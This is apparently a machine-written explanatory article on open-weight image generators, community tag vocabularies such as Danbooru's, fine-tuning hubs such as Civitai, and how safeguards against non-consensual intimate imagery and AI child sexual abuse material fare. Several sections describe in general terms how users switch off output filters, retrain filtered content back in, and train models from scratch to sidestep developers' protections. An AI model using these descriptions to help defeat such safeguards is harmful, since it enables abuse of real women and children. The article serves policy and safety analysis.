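# Community Tags, Fine-Tuning Hubs and the Safeguards on Open Image Models

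## Open image models and the safeguards placed on them

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let people use them through a website or an app. Others release open weights, which means they publish the trained parameters (the numbers that make the model work) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion this way in August 2022, and companies in Germany, China and the United States have since released their own open models.

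Developers usually release open image models with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from producing prohibited images. A safeguard can be in the training data, the weights, the surrounding software or the terms of use. Tag ontologies and fine-tuning hubs, both created by users, affect how well these safeguards work. Tag ontologies are detailed vocabularies of labels, with rules relating one label to another. Fans who catalogue artwork online maintain them, and people who retrain image models use the labels to steer what the models produce. Fine-tuning hubs are websites where users publish and find altered versions of a base model, the general model released by its developer. Many of the files on a hub are adapters, small add-ons that teach a model a new subject or style. Hobbyists use tags and adapters to draw dragons and landscapes, but some people have used them to make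 sexual images of real women and of children.

### From noise to picture

Most open-weight image models in wide use are diffusion models, as Faisal notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (2026). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Stable Diffusion follows a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, whose main idea was to reduce computation by working on a compressed version of the picture. In Stable Diffusion, an encoder network compresses a 512-by-512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to a grid of 16,384 numbers called a latent, and a decoder network turns a latent back into an image.

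During training, the software takes the latent of a captioned picture, adds random noise ε to it, and passes the noisy result z_t to another network, the denoiser. The denoiser also receives the caption y and a number t for the noise level, and it guesses what noise went in. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error of that guess, averaged over a very large number of pictures:

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

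Here ε_θ is the denoiser, and τ(y) is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into lists of numbers. The first Stable Diffusion took its text encoder ready-made from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. (CompVis is the Munich research group that led the work.)

To make a new picture, the software starts from a latent of pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise in it, and the software subtracts part of that estimate. These steps repeat, 50 times in the developers' evaluations, and the decoder then converts the cleaned latent into an image. The prompt guides every step through cross-attention. The denoiser compares each region of the picture with each word of the encoded prompt and draws most on the words that fit that region best. With the prompt "a red kite over a harbour", a patch of sky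 draws on "red" and "kite", while the lower half draws on "harbour". This control depends on what the model has learned to associate with each word. A label that rarely appeared in captions gives the user little control, even if the training set held many matching pictures.

### What a download changes

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, was a closed model. Every request went through OpenAI's machines, so the company could intervene at each step. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported filtering the training data, blocking explicit prompts and celebrity names, checking finished images, requiring a verified email address and suspending suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual content past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular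 people.

Stable Diffusion was released four months later as a downloadable file. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so a good gaming computer could run it. The company included a classifier that removed unwanted pictures after generation. Users could readily adjust this classifier, as the company noted, or switch it off. The training data came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. On the model card, CompVis warned that this set contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms".

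The other protection was a licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). It forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors, to harass others or to break the law, though it does not mention intimate imagery. Anyone who passes on an altered version must pass on the same restrictions. One clause reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the licensor has no way to restrict a copy running offline on a stranger's computer.

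Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, distinguish open models from closed ones by whether users can run and modify them without the developer's oversight. Black Forest Labs, a German company founded by several of Stable Diffusion's original researchers, concedes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that if someone finds a flaw in an open model after release, nobody can withdraw every copy.

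### Which images are at issue

NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery, and the term here includes synthetic sexual images of real people who did not consent to them. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) apply the term to creating such an image with AI, distributing it, and threatening to do either. AI CSAM is child sexual abuse material generated or altered with AI. Ding and her co-authors avoid the older phrases "deepfake pornography" and "child pornography" because "pornography" suggests consent, which the people shown in the deepfakes did not give and children cannot give.

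Neither term covers all sexual imagery. In many countries, consenting adults may lawfully make and share sexual pictures of themselves. A generated sexual picture of an adult who does not exist is not NCII because it depicts no real person who could consent, though it may break a website's rules or a local obscenity law. Hawkins and colleagues label models built for explicit content separately from models built to depict a real person, and a model can carry both labels. Consent is irrelevant when the images depict children, and some countries' laws also cover images of children who do not exist.

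These distinctions are difficult for automatic safeguards to make because software can detect nudity but cannot determine from the image alone whether the person consented. When Black Forest Labs had its models tested, human labellers judged potential NCII partly by whether the figure was undressed and identifiable from the prompt, the input photographs or general knowledge. A developer who tries to prevent NCII within the model itself will tend to suppress all nudity, including in lawful images.

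### Where a safeguard can sit

| Safeguard | What the developer or operator does | On a hosted service | On a user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Removes unwanted pictures before training | Holds, with gaps | Present at download; further training can undo it |
| Changes to the weights | Retrains the model to suppress a concept | Holds, with gaps | Present at download; further training can undo it |
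| Prompt and output filters | Screens requests or finished pictures with separate software | Hold while the operator runs them | Hold only if the user leaves them on |
| Licence terms | Forbids certain uses | Operator can cut off violators | Bind in law; no technical enforcement |
| Account enforcement | Suspends or reports users | Holds if the operator acts | Absent: there is no account |

Data filtering is the oldest of the safeguards that stay with a model when its file is downloaded. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image models, first dropped images that an earlier safety revision of LAION had excluded, then removed every picture that any of several nudity detectors flagged. The two passes removed about 2.5 million pictures and left 118.6 million. *MONET* concedes that no such process can guarantee perfect coverage.

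Within months of its first release, Stability AI tried filtering on a large scale, removing adult content from the training set for version 2.0, according to its November 2022 announcement, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Users protested, The Decoder reported in *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, and Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, answered that they could train the missing content back in. He added that no critic had explained why one model should contain both sexual content and images of children. In December the company loosened the filter because it had removed so many pictures of people that users struggled to generate them, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022).

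The effect on the hubs was still large. On Civitai, the most prominent hub for sexual content, Kamachee and colleagues counted 186 altered models with a sexual-content tag built on Stable Diffusion version 2, compared with 37,075 built on version 1 and 19,015 on SDXL, the successor released in July 2023. They interpreted this as a success for filtering but acknowledged that changes in architecture or taste may have contributed. However, the counts mainly reflect which model people chose to build on. Version 1 was still available to download, so people who disliked version 2 did not have to repair it.

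In a controlled experiment reported in *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model repeatedly on sets of pictures that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images. They then tested each version with 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of them meant to provoke unsafe output. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, 26.4% of the results were unsafe. With no unsafe training pictures, the figure was still 16.6%, and a much stricter filter reduced it only to 13.6%. They think the most likely explanation is that the model combines separately harmless elements into unsafe scenes. When they trained the cleanest full-size model further on a small set of attractive, safe photographs, its unsafe share rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Users of the hubs routinely retrain models to produce better-looking pictures, so they may undo some of the benefit of filtering without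 any ill intent. "Unsafe" in this study covers nine categories, from nudity to weapons. The researchers did not test for NCII or CSAM, which they could not lawfully have done.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examines whether removing images of children from a model's training data prevents it from depicting their abuse. Its experiments use a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Current detectors failed to find every child in the training set, and the few images they missed were enough for the model to generate the stand-in with a few more attempts. Further training could restore the concept even after perfect filtering. The paper concludes that filtering out children gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none.

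That is compatible with the view of Kamachee and colleagues that filtering substantially raises the barrier to misuse. A capable person can get round the filter, but the experience of version 2 suggests that many people will not go to the trouble, at least while an easier model is available.

Developers can also train the finished model further so that it ignores a concept or renders it harmlessly, but this meets the same difficulty. Black Forest Labs did this with FLUX.2, its current family of open models, and hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack the models with nearly 4,000 prompts. Black Forest Labs reports that the extra training cut successful attacks by 77 to 98%, and that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models. It also says the tests did not measure resistance to fine-tuning or adapters, which matters most on a hub. Kamachee and colleagues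 find in their review of the research that most methods of removing a concept break easily under further training, though some newer ones last longer.

Filters are separate programs placed before or after the model. A common kind of prompt filter, in the outline that *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives, turns the prompt into numbers and compares it with a list P of forbidden concepts. It blocks prompt p if, for any entry p* on the list,

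distance(f(p), f(p*)) < τ

where f is the text encoder and τ is a threshold that the operator picks. Suppose a school's drawing tool bans spiders. The filter will catch "tarantula" even though the word is not on the list, because the two sit close together. If the school raises τ to catch "eight-legged creature" as well, it may start refusing octopuses. On a hosted service the school can keep adjusting. On a home computer the user can delete the filter, and the makers of open models can only ask for one. In NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, a page for people who want to run a small FLUX.2 model, the company leaves content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls to them.

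Licences are more enforceable than their poor reputation suggests, but mainly against parties that can be located. Black Forest Labs sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, but it has no comparable way to find a person working alone at home. Account enforcement cannot reach that person either. Even on a closed service, it depends on the operator's willingness to act. Users of Grok, the closed system of Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour in late December 2025, according to a figure cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

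### The open models of 2026

Current open models are more capable than Stable Diffusion was, and they accept images as well as text. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, released in September 2026, has 7 billion parameters, runs on consumer graphics cards and accepts up to ten reference pictures, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026). MiniMax, another Chinese company, followed in November with H3-Image, which accepts sixteen, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026). In 2022 a user who wanted a particular person's likeness generally had to train the model on photographs first. A model that edits reference pictures can start from a photograph, so safeguards now have to cover uploaded images as well as prompts. Generation methods are also beginning to vary. The image model that Nvidia opened in November 2026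 builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, Faisal reports.

Some licences have become more restrictive and others more permissive. Nvidia's permits only non-commercial research and evaluation, and the licences for the larger FLUX.2 models also prohibit commercial use. The smallest FLUX.2 models use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. Developers have been less open about training data than about weights. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that they usually do not disclose details of this data, and the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records no list of data sources for FLUX.2.

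Across 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year on their mostly hostile prompts. Nudity stayed flat, which is consistent with developers filtering specifically for it. These results describe models as their developers released them, but the hubs mainly distribute altered models. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of testing a model after hostile fine-tuning in the technical reports for ten popular open video generators. It therefore remains unclear which safeguards survive once a community can relabel, retrain and redistribute a model.

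## How community tags became a control language for image models

A community that wants to retrain an image model needs labelled pictures, and fans of Japanese illustration had been labelling pictures for 17 years before Stable Diffusion appeared. Their best-known collection is Danbooru, an English-language site that opened in May 2005, according to *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024). Danbooru's users gather artwork from around the web and describe each picture with short labels called tags to make it searchable. Model builders later trained on the pictures and tags together, so people could use the same tag that found existing drawings of red capes to generate new ones.

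### An imageboard and its rules

Danbooru began as a place for a group of friends to store pictures they liked, according to the *Danbooru* entry on Fanlore, a fan-culture wiki. After strangers joined and some posted spam, the site closed for a while, then reopened with posting guidelines. A trusted user now usually has to approve a new picture within three days, or it disappears from normal view. Most pictures come from Twitter and the Japanese art site Pixiv, and uploaders do not ask the artists' permission.

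Danbooru sorts its tags into five categories. Artist tags name who drew the picture, copyright tags name the series or game it belongs to, and character tags name the figures in it. General tags describe what a viewer can see, such as the number of figures, their clothing and poses, their surroundings and the framing of the scene. Meta tags record facts about the file, such as its resolution. Uploaders also rate each picture for sexual content, which the site allows. By the end of 2021, Danbooru had about 4.9 million pictures and 162 million applied tags, or roughly 33 per picture.

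Taggers follow shared rules. According to Fanlore, they may not use subjective labels such as "awesome", and they normally write the names of characters and series in the language of the original work, using Latin letters. They can look up a tag's meaning in the site's wiki. Its entry for "monochrome", as copied in *danbooru wiki 2026* on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, covers any image "drawn in predominantly one color", including sepia or blue. The entry includes an instruction to add "greyscale" to pictures with more shades of grey. It also lists Japanese and Chinese names for the tag and the number of pictures that carry it, 794,492. By June 2024 the wiki had 189,161 pages, according to Hugging Face's *Danbooru Full Wiki Dataset*.

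That dataset also contains two kinds of rule that connect tags. An alias replaces a synonym or variant spelling with the preferred tag, so "automobile" might become "car". An implication adds a broader tag whenever someone applies a narrower one, so "tabby cat" might add "cat". The help page *advanced parents*, written for a different tagging program, states that under an implication every file with the narrower tag should also have the broader one, "without exception".

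### Part ontology, part folksonomy

In information science, an ontology is a formal scheme of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. A folksonomy is a set of labels that grows out of use, without an overall plan. Danbooru's tags are a folksonomy that its users have partly organised into an ontology. They coined tags as they needed them and later added definitions, aliases and implications.

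The organising is far from complete, as Chen and Zwicker (2021) found when they used the tags for research in *Transfer Learning for Pose Estimation of Illustrated Characters*. The 392,000 distinct tags included "hand in hair", "adjusting hair" and "hair tucking", which overlap and are vaguely defined. Taggers also disagreed about whether a character's hair was aqua or blue. Chen and Zwicker wrote their own rulebook, which combined 2,027 of the raw tags into 1,062 clearer classes. A full ontology would have made most of that work unnecessary, so the phrase "tag ontology" describes Danbooru only loosely. Still, the partial structure makes its tags much more regular than most labels on the web.

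Hashtags, for example, have no binding definitions, and people often add them to attract readers or make a joke. Pixiv's tags are somewhere in between. Users can make up tags freely, although people other than the artist have limited rights to edit them, and some tags record viewers' reactions to a work, according to Pixiv's *The Word "Tag" as the Tag*. A reaction tag may help someone find popular pictures, but it is little use for training an image model, because two pictures that provoke the same reaction may look nothing alike.

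Prose captions can express relations that a list of tags cannot, such as which of two people is holding the umbrella. However, the captions that early image models learned from were mostly text that happened to accompany a picture on a web page. *Lens* (2026), Microsoft's paper on its image model of that name, describes such text as often short and underspecified, and sometimes incorrect. A website might caption a picture "Knight at sunset", while a Danbooru tagger would also list the cape, sword, horse and viewing angle.

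### Training software to apply the tags

An auto-tagger extends this work to pictures that no volunteer has labelled. An ordinary image classifier picks one answer from a list, such as "cat" or "dog". An auto-tagger gives every tag in its vocabulary a separate probability, since a picture can show a hat, a smile and a castle at once. It learns by comparing those probabilities with the tags that people applied. Chen and Zwicker trained theirs to minimise this loss on each picture:

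L(y, ŷ) = (1/C) Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ) · BCE(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

BCE(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = −yᵢ log ŷᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ)

The sum runs over all C tags in the vocabulary. The label yᵢ is 1 if the picture has tag i and 0 otherwise, ŷᵢ is the probability that the tagger assigns to that tag, and wᵢ is a weight. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the tagger assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer. If a picture has the tag "hat", the penalty before weighting is about 0.1 when the tagger gives that tag a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it gives a probability of 0.1.

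The weights are there because any one picture has a few dozen tags and lacks thousands. Without them, a tagger could keep its average loss low by predicting that nearly every tag is absent. Chen and Zwicker therefore gave more weight to rare tags when they are present:

wᵢ(1) = 1 / (2rᵢ)  and  wᵢ(0) = 1 / (2(1 − rᵢ)),  where  rᵢ = √Nᵢ / (√Nᵢ + √(N − Nᵢ))

N is the number of training pictures and Nᵢ is the number with tag i. For a tag on 1% of the pictures, the weight is about 5.5 when the tag is present and 0.55 when it is absent, a ratio of ten to one. Without the square roots the ratio would be 99 to one, which the researchers found made training unstable.

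Weighting does not solve the problem of missing tags. A Danbooru picture without the tag "hat" may still show a hat that nobody tagged. Chen and Zwicker removed every picture with fewer than 12 positive tags because its tagging was probably incomplete. Together with their other filters, this cut the collection from 2.83 million pictures to 837,000. *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2020) changes the training loss instead, giving less weight to absent labels that the model already classifies easily and ignoring those that look like labelling mistakes.

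Hobbyists can afford to build auto-taggers. One, who posts as MrSmilingWolf, trained an auto-tagger on 1.55 million pictures in about 700 hours on a single rented machine, spreading the work over four months to suit a budget. Adapter makers have since adopted auto-taggers to caption their own training pictures. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) could identify which tagging system the makers had used from metadata in the adapter files on Civitai. Tags that Danbooru's volunteers developed for drawings can therefore be applied to pictures that were never on the site.

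### From 34 attributes to a prompt

People used tags to control image generators well before diffusion models became popular. In *Towards the Automatic Anime Characters Creation with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built a generator of cartoon faces with 34 controls, including hair colour, eye colour, glasses and a smile. They took their pictures from a website that sells Japanese games because they thought pictures on image boards were too uneven in style and quality. The shop's pictures had no tags, so the researchers labelled them with an existing auto-tagger. For mutually exclusive labels, such as hair colours, they kept the most probable one. They accepted any other label with a probability of at least 0.25.

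Their generator took a list of random numbers and a list of 34 attributes. A second network scored each face on whether it looked real and showed the requested attributes, and the team used those scores to train the generator. When they held the random numbers fixed and varied the attributes, the faces kept roughly the same shape and direction while features such as hair colour changed. A user could therefore vary some parts of a picture separately from the rest.

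The control was uneven, though. Jin and colleagues generated 20 faces for each attribute and checked them by eye. All the faces meant to have blonde, brown or black hair were correct, but only 70% of those meant to have blue hair were. Hats and glasses often came out distorted, even though about 5% of the training pictures showed them. Orange eyes worked fairly well with only 49 examples. They concluded that a model can learn a colour from very few pictures but needs many more to learn an object with a complicated shape.

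Diffusion models removed the fixed list of 34. Their text encoders accept any words, so a developer can train on pictures captioned with lists of tags, and users can then write prompts in the same form. Park, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Illustrious*, list several anime models trained this way on 2 to 8 million pictures each, all built on Stability AI's SDXL. For their own model, also called Illustrious, they followed the company NovelAI in putting each picture's tags in a fixed order, with the number of figures first, then character names, and later the general description. They believe this order works somewhat like training a model to follow instructions. They also added tags for a picture's age and its score among Danbooru's users, so people could request a recent style or a popular one.

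When a user enters a list of tags, the software usually strengthens their effect through classifier-free guidance. During training, the developer removes the caption from some pictures, so that the model learns to work both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation, the software obtains a noise estimate of each kind and exaggerates the difference between them. *AniMatrix* (2026), Tencent's paper on an anime video model, gives the standard form, which in the notation used earlier for Stable Diffusion is:

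ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

As before, ε_θ is the denoiser, z_t is the noisy latent, t is the noise level, and τ(y) is the encoded prompt y, which here is a list of tags. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty prompt, w is the guidance scale the user chooses, and ε̂ is the final noise estimate the software uses. Suppose the denoiser's estimate for one number in the latent is 0.20 without a prompt and 0.26 with the tags. The software uses 0.26 if w is 1, but if w is 5 it uses 0.20 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.50, which moves the picture much further toward the tags.

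### Changing one thing at a time

The following prompts describe the same knight. Prompt B changes only the framing and prompt C changes only the colour of the cape.

| Part of the picture | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of figures | one | one | one |
| Subject | knight, armour | knight, armour | knight, armour |
| Clothing colour | blue cape | blue cape | **red cape** |
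| Pose | standing | standing | standing |
| Setting | castle | castle | castle |
| Framing | upper body | **full body** | upper body |

If the user starts all three pictures from the same random noise and keeps w the same, any difference between them comes from the tag that changed. Prompt C should give much the same picture with a red cape. Prompt B will change more of the picture, since the model has to add legs and ground and make the knight smaller. The castle may shift as a result, even though the user changed only one tag.

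Someone could also write "a knight in a blue cape, shown from the waist up" and edit that sentence, but tags have some advantages here. The label for a given framing is always the same, whereas caption writers might use "waist-up", "half-length" or "bust", or not mention framing. This gives the model many examples that link one label to one visible feature. Tagged pictures also come with dozens of labels, so the model gets information about the background and pose as well as the main subject.

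The ability to vary parts separately depends on the training pictures too. A model can learn that "blue" and "cape" are different things only if it has seen capes in other colours and blue on other clothes. Most of the clips Tencent's team had in the style of the film director Makoto Shinkai showed scenery, so a model trained on them might have learned that the style meant landscapes. The team therefore made sure that each style had a minimum number of examples of each kind of content. Tags make such gaps easy to find, because a developer can count how often two labels occur together.

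This case for tags rests more on how the models learn than on direct comparisons. An ideal test would train two identical models on the same pictures, one with tags and the other with equally detailed prose. In a related test on 130 million pictures, the Lens team got better results with long prose captions than with short ones. Some of the apparent advantage of tags over ordinary web captions may therefore come from their detail, which good prose can also provide.

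### Where tags fail

If many training pictures show hats but lack the tag "hat", an image generator will associate hats with whatever other tags those pictures have. It will then draw hats nobody requested, and users will find it hard to keep them out, because they use the same tag to exclude something as to request it. Developers commonly leave out some tags at random during training so that a model copes with incomplete prompts. Park and colleagues found that when this removed the tags for sexual content, the model occasionally produced such content unprompted. They therefore always kept those tags, and report that users could then suppress the content effectively.

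Rare and ambiguous tags cause other errors. On Danbooru, "doctor" can mean the profession or a particular character, and an early version of Illustrious confused the two. Park and colleagues later reduced the confusion by adding generated pictures with clearer captions. The vocabulary also covers objects better than actions. Illustrious could draw "stained glass" or a "sword" accurately but struggled with "covering wound with left hand", because too few pictures showed anything so specific.

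Lists of tags are weakest when a picture has more than one figure. The tags "two figures, red coat, blue coat, hat" do not specify who is wearing the hat. A model trained on such lists may put a colour or a garment on the wrong figure. Chen and Zwicker avoided the problem by using only pictures of one character. Prose can specify who wears what, though a model may still get it wrong. Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026), in *Asuka-FM*, trained a small model on prose captions, and it scored only 45% at giving each object its requested colour.

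### Three systems from 2026

Danbooru's users never finished organizing its tags, and researchers are still trying to. For *AnimeAdapter*, Han (2026) started from a copy of the site's records with about 9.1 million entries and sorted roughly 4,600 common tags into six groups: the identity and number of figures, framing, style, overall posture, details of the body and clothing, and visual patterns. To test whether a model could change one part of a picture while keeping the rest, Han replaced tags with others of the same kind, much as in the knight example. AnimeAdapter also takes a character's appearance from a reference picture, because words alone cannot specify every detail of an outfit, so the tags mainly describe what should change.

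Tencent's team designed the vocabulary for its AniMatrix model from the top down. The tags are professional animation terms, grouped under style, motion, camera and visual effects, and a dictionary of aliases treats "dolly zoom" and "vertigo shot" as the same thing. The model receives these tags separately from the prose part of a prompt because, the team argues, tags get lost when a user mixes them into a paragraph. The text encoder may break an unusual term into fragments, and it cannot mark one tag as a camera term and another as a style term. Prose also outnumbers the tags. In a prompt with 100 pieces of prose and five tags, each tag would receive less than 1% of the model's attention if the model spread it evenly.

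With separate inputs, the user can set the strength of each:

ε̂ = ε_∅ + w_text · (ε_text − ε_∅) + w_tag · (ε_text+tag − ε_text)

Here ε_∅ is the denoiser's estimate with no prompt, ε_text is its estimate with the prose alone, and ε_text+tag is its estimate with both. The scales w_text and w_tag control the strength of the prose and of the tags. Raising w_tag strengthens only what the tags add to the prose. The developers also trained the model on prompts whose tags and prose deliberately conflicted, such as a "close-up" tag with a description of a wide shot, so that it would follow the tag.

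Professional animators ranked AniMatrix first on four of five measures, and it scored 22.4% higher on understanding prompts than Seedance-Pro 1.0, a general video model. These results are encouraging, but the two systems also differ in data and training, so the comparison cannot show how much the separate tag input contributed.

Asuka-FM is more relevant to what an individual could do at home. Rodrigo González and colleagues trained a general image model from scratch on 625,000 pictures with prose captions. Training took 161 hours on one consumer graphics card, which would have cost $53.20 at rental prices. The team then trained a separate anime model on 337,000 pictures from Danbooru, using an auto-tagger to fill in details that the site's users had left out. To keep common tags from dominating, they gave more weight to pictures with rare tags. In their formula, a tag on half of the pictures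 contributes about 0.7 to the average that sets a picture's extra weight, while a tag on one picture in a thousand contributes about 6.9.

These are small models, and the general one scored 0.609 on a standard test of prompt-following, compared with 0.840 for a much larger open model. They also depended on other people's work, including the network from FLUX.2 that compresses pictures. Even so, they weaken an assumption behind many safeguards, that users will start from a base model a company has already filtered. Someone who trains from scratch chooses the pictures and labels, and can ignore whatever a company did to its own model.

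### Whether prose has replaced tags

Newer models follow prose prompts much better than the first Stable Diffusion did, and most users of general-purpose models no longer need to know tags. Lens was trained on 800 million images with captions that averaged 109 words, all written by a language model. A separate language model can expand a user's vague request into a detailed prompt in the style of those captions. Anime models have moved in the same direction. The first version of Illustrious handled long sentences poorly, and Park and colleagues trained later versions on a mixture of tags and prose.

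Machine-written prose has its own defects, however. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, examined an existing set of prose captions for Danbooru pictures. They found that 77% opened with a stock phrase such as "The image shows", and almost all began with one of the same hundred openings. The researchers had a captioning model write new captions for about 11.3 million Danbooru pictures, phrased like user prompts, and did the same for several collections of photographs. They compared the new captions with earlier ones in five collections. In four of these, including Danbooru, the first 64 words of a new caption contained on average between 3.4 and 6.4 more details that a checking model could confirm in the picture.

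Better prose has therefore reduced the need for tags mainly in general-purpose models. Anime models still use them. Asuka-FM's anime version learned from lists of tags, and AniMatrix gives tags priority over prose. Later versions of Illustrious learned from both Danbooru tags and prose, so someone who prompts them with an ordinary sentence may still be drawing on distinctions that Danbooru's volunteers made years earlier.

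## What the tag vocabularies carry into trained models

Danbooru's vocabulary includes many labels for sexual content, including some for rape and for drawings that sexualise children. In a 2026 study in *Big Data & Society*, Wagner and Cetinic tried to measure how much of this vocabulary reaches the models people share. They argue that a tagger trained on Danbooru carries the norms of one small community into unrelated work.

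### Reading the captions inside adapter files

Training an adapter requires captioned pictures. Some training programs save the captions' wording in the finished file, with a count of how often each label occurred. Wagner and Cetinic give the example of an adapter trained on 108 pictures, whose file gives counts of 51 for "sword" and 49 for "kimono". Outsiders can therefore learn something about training pictures they never see.

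The researchers looked for this text in the 40,000 most downloaded files on Civitai and sorted it by style. Taggers trained on Danbooru produce short labels, such as "red dress, white background". The main alternative, CLIP Interrogator, produces something closer to a sentence, such as "a woman wearing a red dress". It uses CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, to score a picture x against every term w in a word list:

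s(x, w) = u(x) · v(w) / (‖u(x)‖ ‖v(w)‖)

Here u(x) and v(w) are the lists of numbers that CLIP computes for the picture and the term, and a higher score means a better match. The word list covers artists, media and art movements. It has a few violent terms and no explicit sexual ones.

To recognise Danbooru's vocabulary, Wagner and Cetinic built a taxonomy of 35,559 terms from the site's tag groups, together with their aliases and implications. If a file had fewer than five matches, they recorded its captioning system as unknown.

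### What the percentages are percentages of

Wagner and Cetinic report that more than 70% of the adapters matched Danbooru's vocabulary and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator. Both figures refer only to adapters with readable captions, which were a minority. Of the 40,000 files, 34,153 were adapters, and 23,002 of those had no caption text. The data behind the paper's chart, posted online as *Updated Sankey Diagram*, give these counts for the other 11,151:

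| What the captions contained | Adapters | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danbooru vocabulary | 7,830 | 11,151 with captions | 70.2% |
| CLIP Interrogator wording | 1,572 | 11,151 with captions | 14.1% |
| Neither, or too little to tell | 1,749 | 11,151 with captions | 15.7% |
| Danbooru vocabulary, in models of real people | 991 | 2,327 models of real people with captions | 42.6% |
| At least one tag from the sexual category | 4,970 | 11,151 with captions | 44.6% |
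| A tag for sexualised minors | 627 | 11,151 with captions | 5.6% |
| A tag for rape | 189 | 11,151 with captions | 1.7% |

Most of these shares agree with the paper, but three of its statements need correcting. The paper reports that the researchers could identify the tagging system for about 11,000 models, but the actual number was 9,402. It reports that "about half" of the captioned adapters had a sexual tag, but the share is nearer 45%. It also gives 2.1% for the rape tag, which would be right if the total were the 8,824 captioned adapters that do not depict a real person, so the researchers may have divided by the wrong number. The figure for sexualised minors adds the counts for two tags, so it is slightly too high if some adapters had both.

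The missing captions are a bigger problem. Adapters known to match Danbooru make up 23% of all 34,153. The share with a sexual tag could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the uncaptioned adapters had one, to 82%, if all of them did. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but adapters with and without captions may differ. A file may lack captions because of the program that made it or because its maker removed them.

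The sample is also limited to popular files, about a sixth of everything Civitai hosted, so it is a reasonable guide to what people download but not to what they make. An adapter counted as sexual if even one of its training pictures had a sexual tag, so an adapter with one such picture out of 200 was counted the same as one trained entirely on them.

Danbooru's vocabulary appeared in 42.6% of the models of real people and 77.5% of the other captioned adapters. Of the 2,327 models of real people, 238 (about 10%) had a sexual tag, compared with 54% of the others. The lower rate of sexual tags is little reassurance, because a third of the models of real people had captions from CLIP Interrogator, which has no explicit sexual terms, and because an adapter trained entirely on clothed photographs can still contribute a face to a sexual picture.

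### Whether the labels do harm of their own

If someone collects sexual drawings, an accurate auto-tagger will give them sexual tags, and the adapter would have learned from the same drawings under any other vocabulary. Of the adapters that matched Danbooru, 63% had at least one sexual tag, compared with under 3% of those that matched CLIP Interrogator. That gap reflects the two vocabularies as well as the pictures, so it doesn't measure how much more sexual the Danbooru group's pictures were.

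The choice of vocabulary also depends on the subject. Uploaders tagged almost a third of all models on Civitai "anime". Someone training an adapter on an anime character has good reason to use Danbooru's labels, since many anime base models already respond to them. The training pictures may also have come from Danbooru with its volunteers' tags attached, in which case no auto-tagger was involved.

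Taggers make mistakes, too. In *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, dbzer0 reports that most false alarms in software meant to detect sexual images of children came from anime, a style that makes adult women look very young. (dbzer0 founded AI Horde, a service on which volunteers lend their computers to generate images for other people.) Some of the 627 adapters with tags for sexualised minors may contain similar errors, but an adapter learns from a wrong label whether or not its maker read the captions.

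A caption therefore cannot prove what its maker intended. The tags that uploaders choose to advertise a finished model are better evidence. Hawkins and colleagues found two plainly sexual tags more than 5,000 times among 34,440 models tagged as celebrities. Wagner and Cetinic found that 21% of models tagged "woman" also had a tag advertising sex appeal, compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man". Even these tags need careful interpretation. One popular adapter for imitating oil painting and watercolour was tagged "female", perhaps because the tag brought in more searches.

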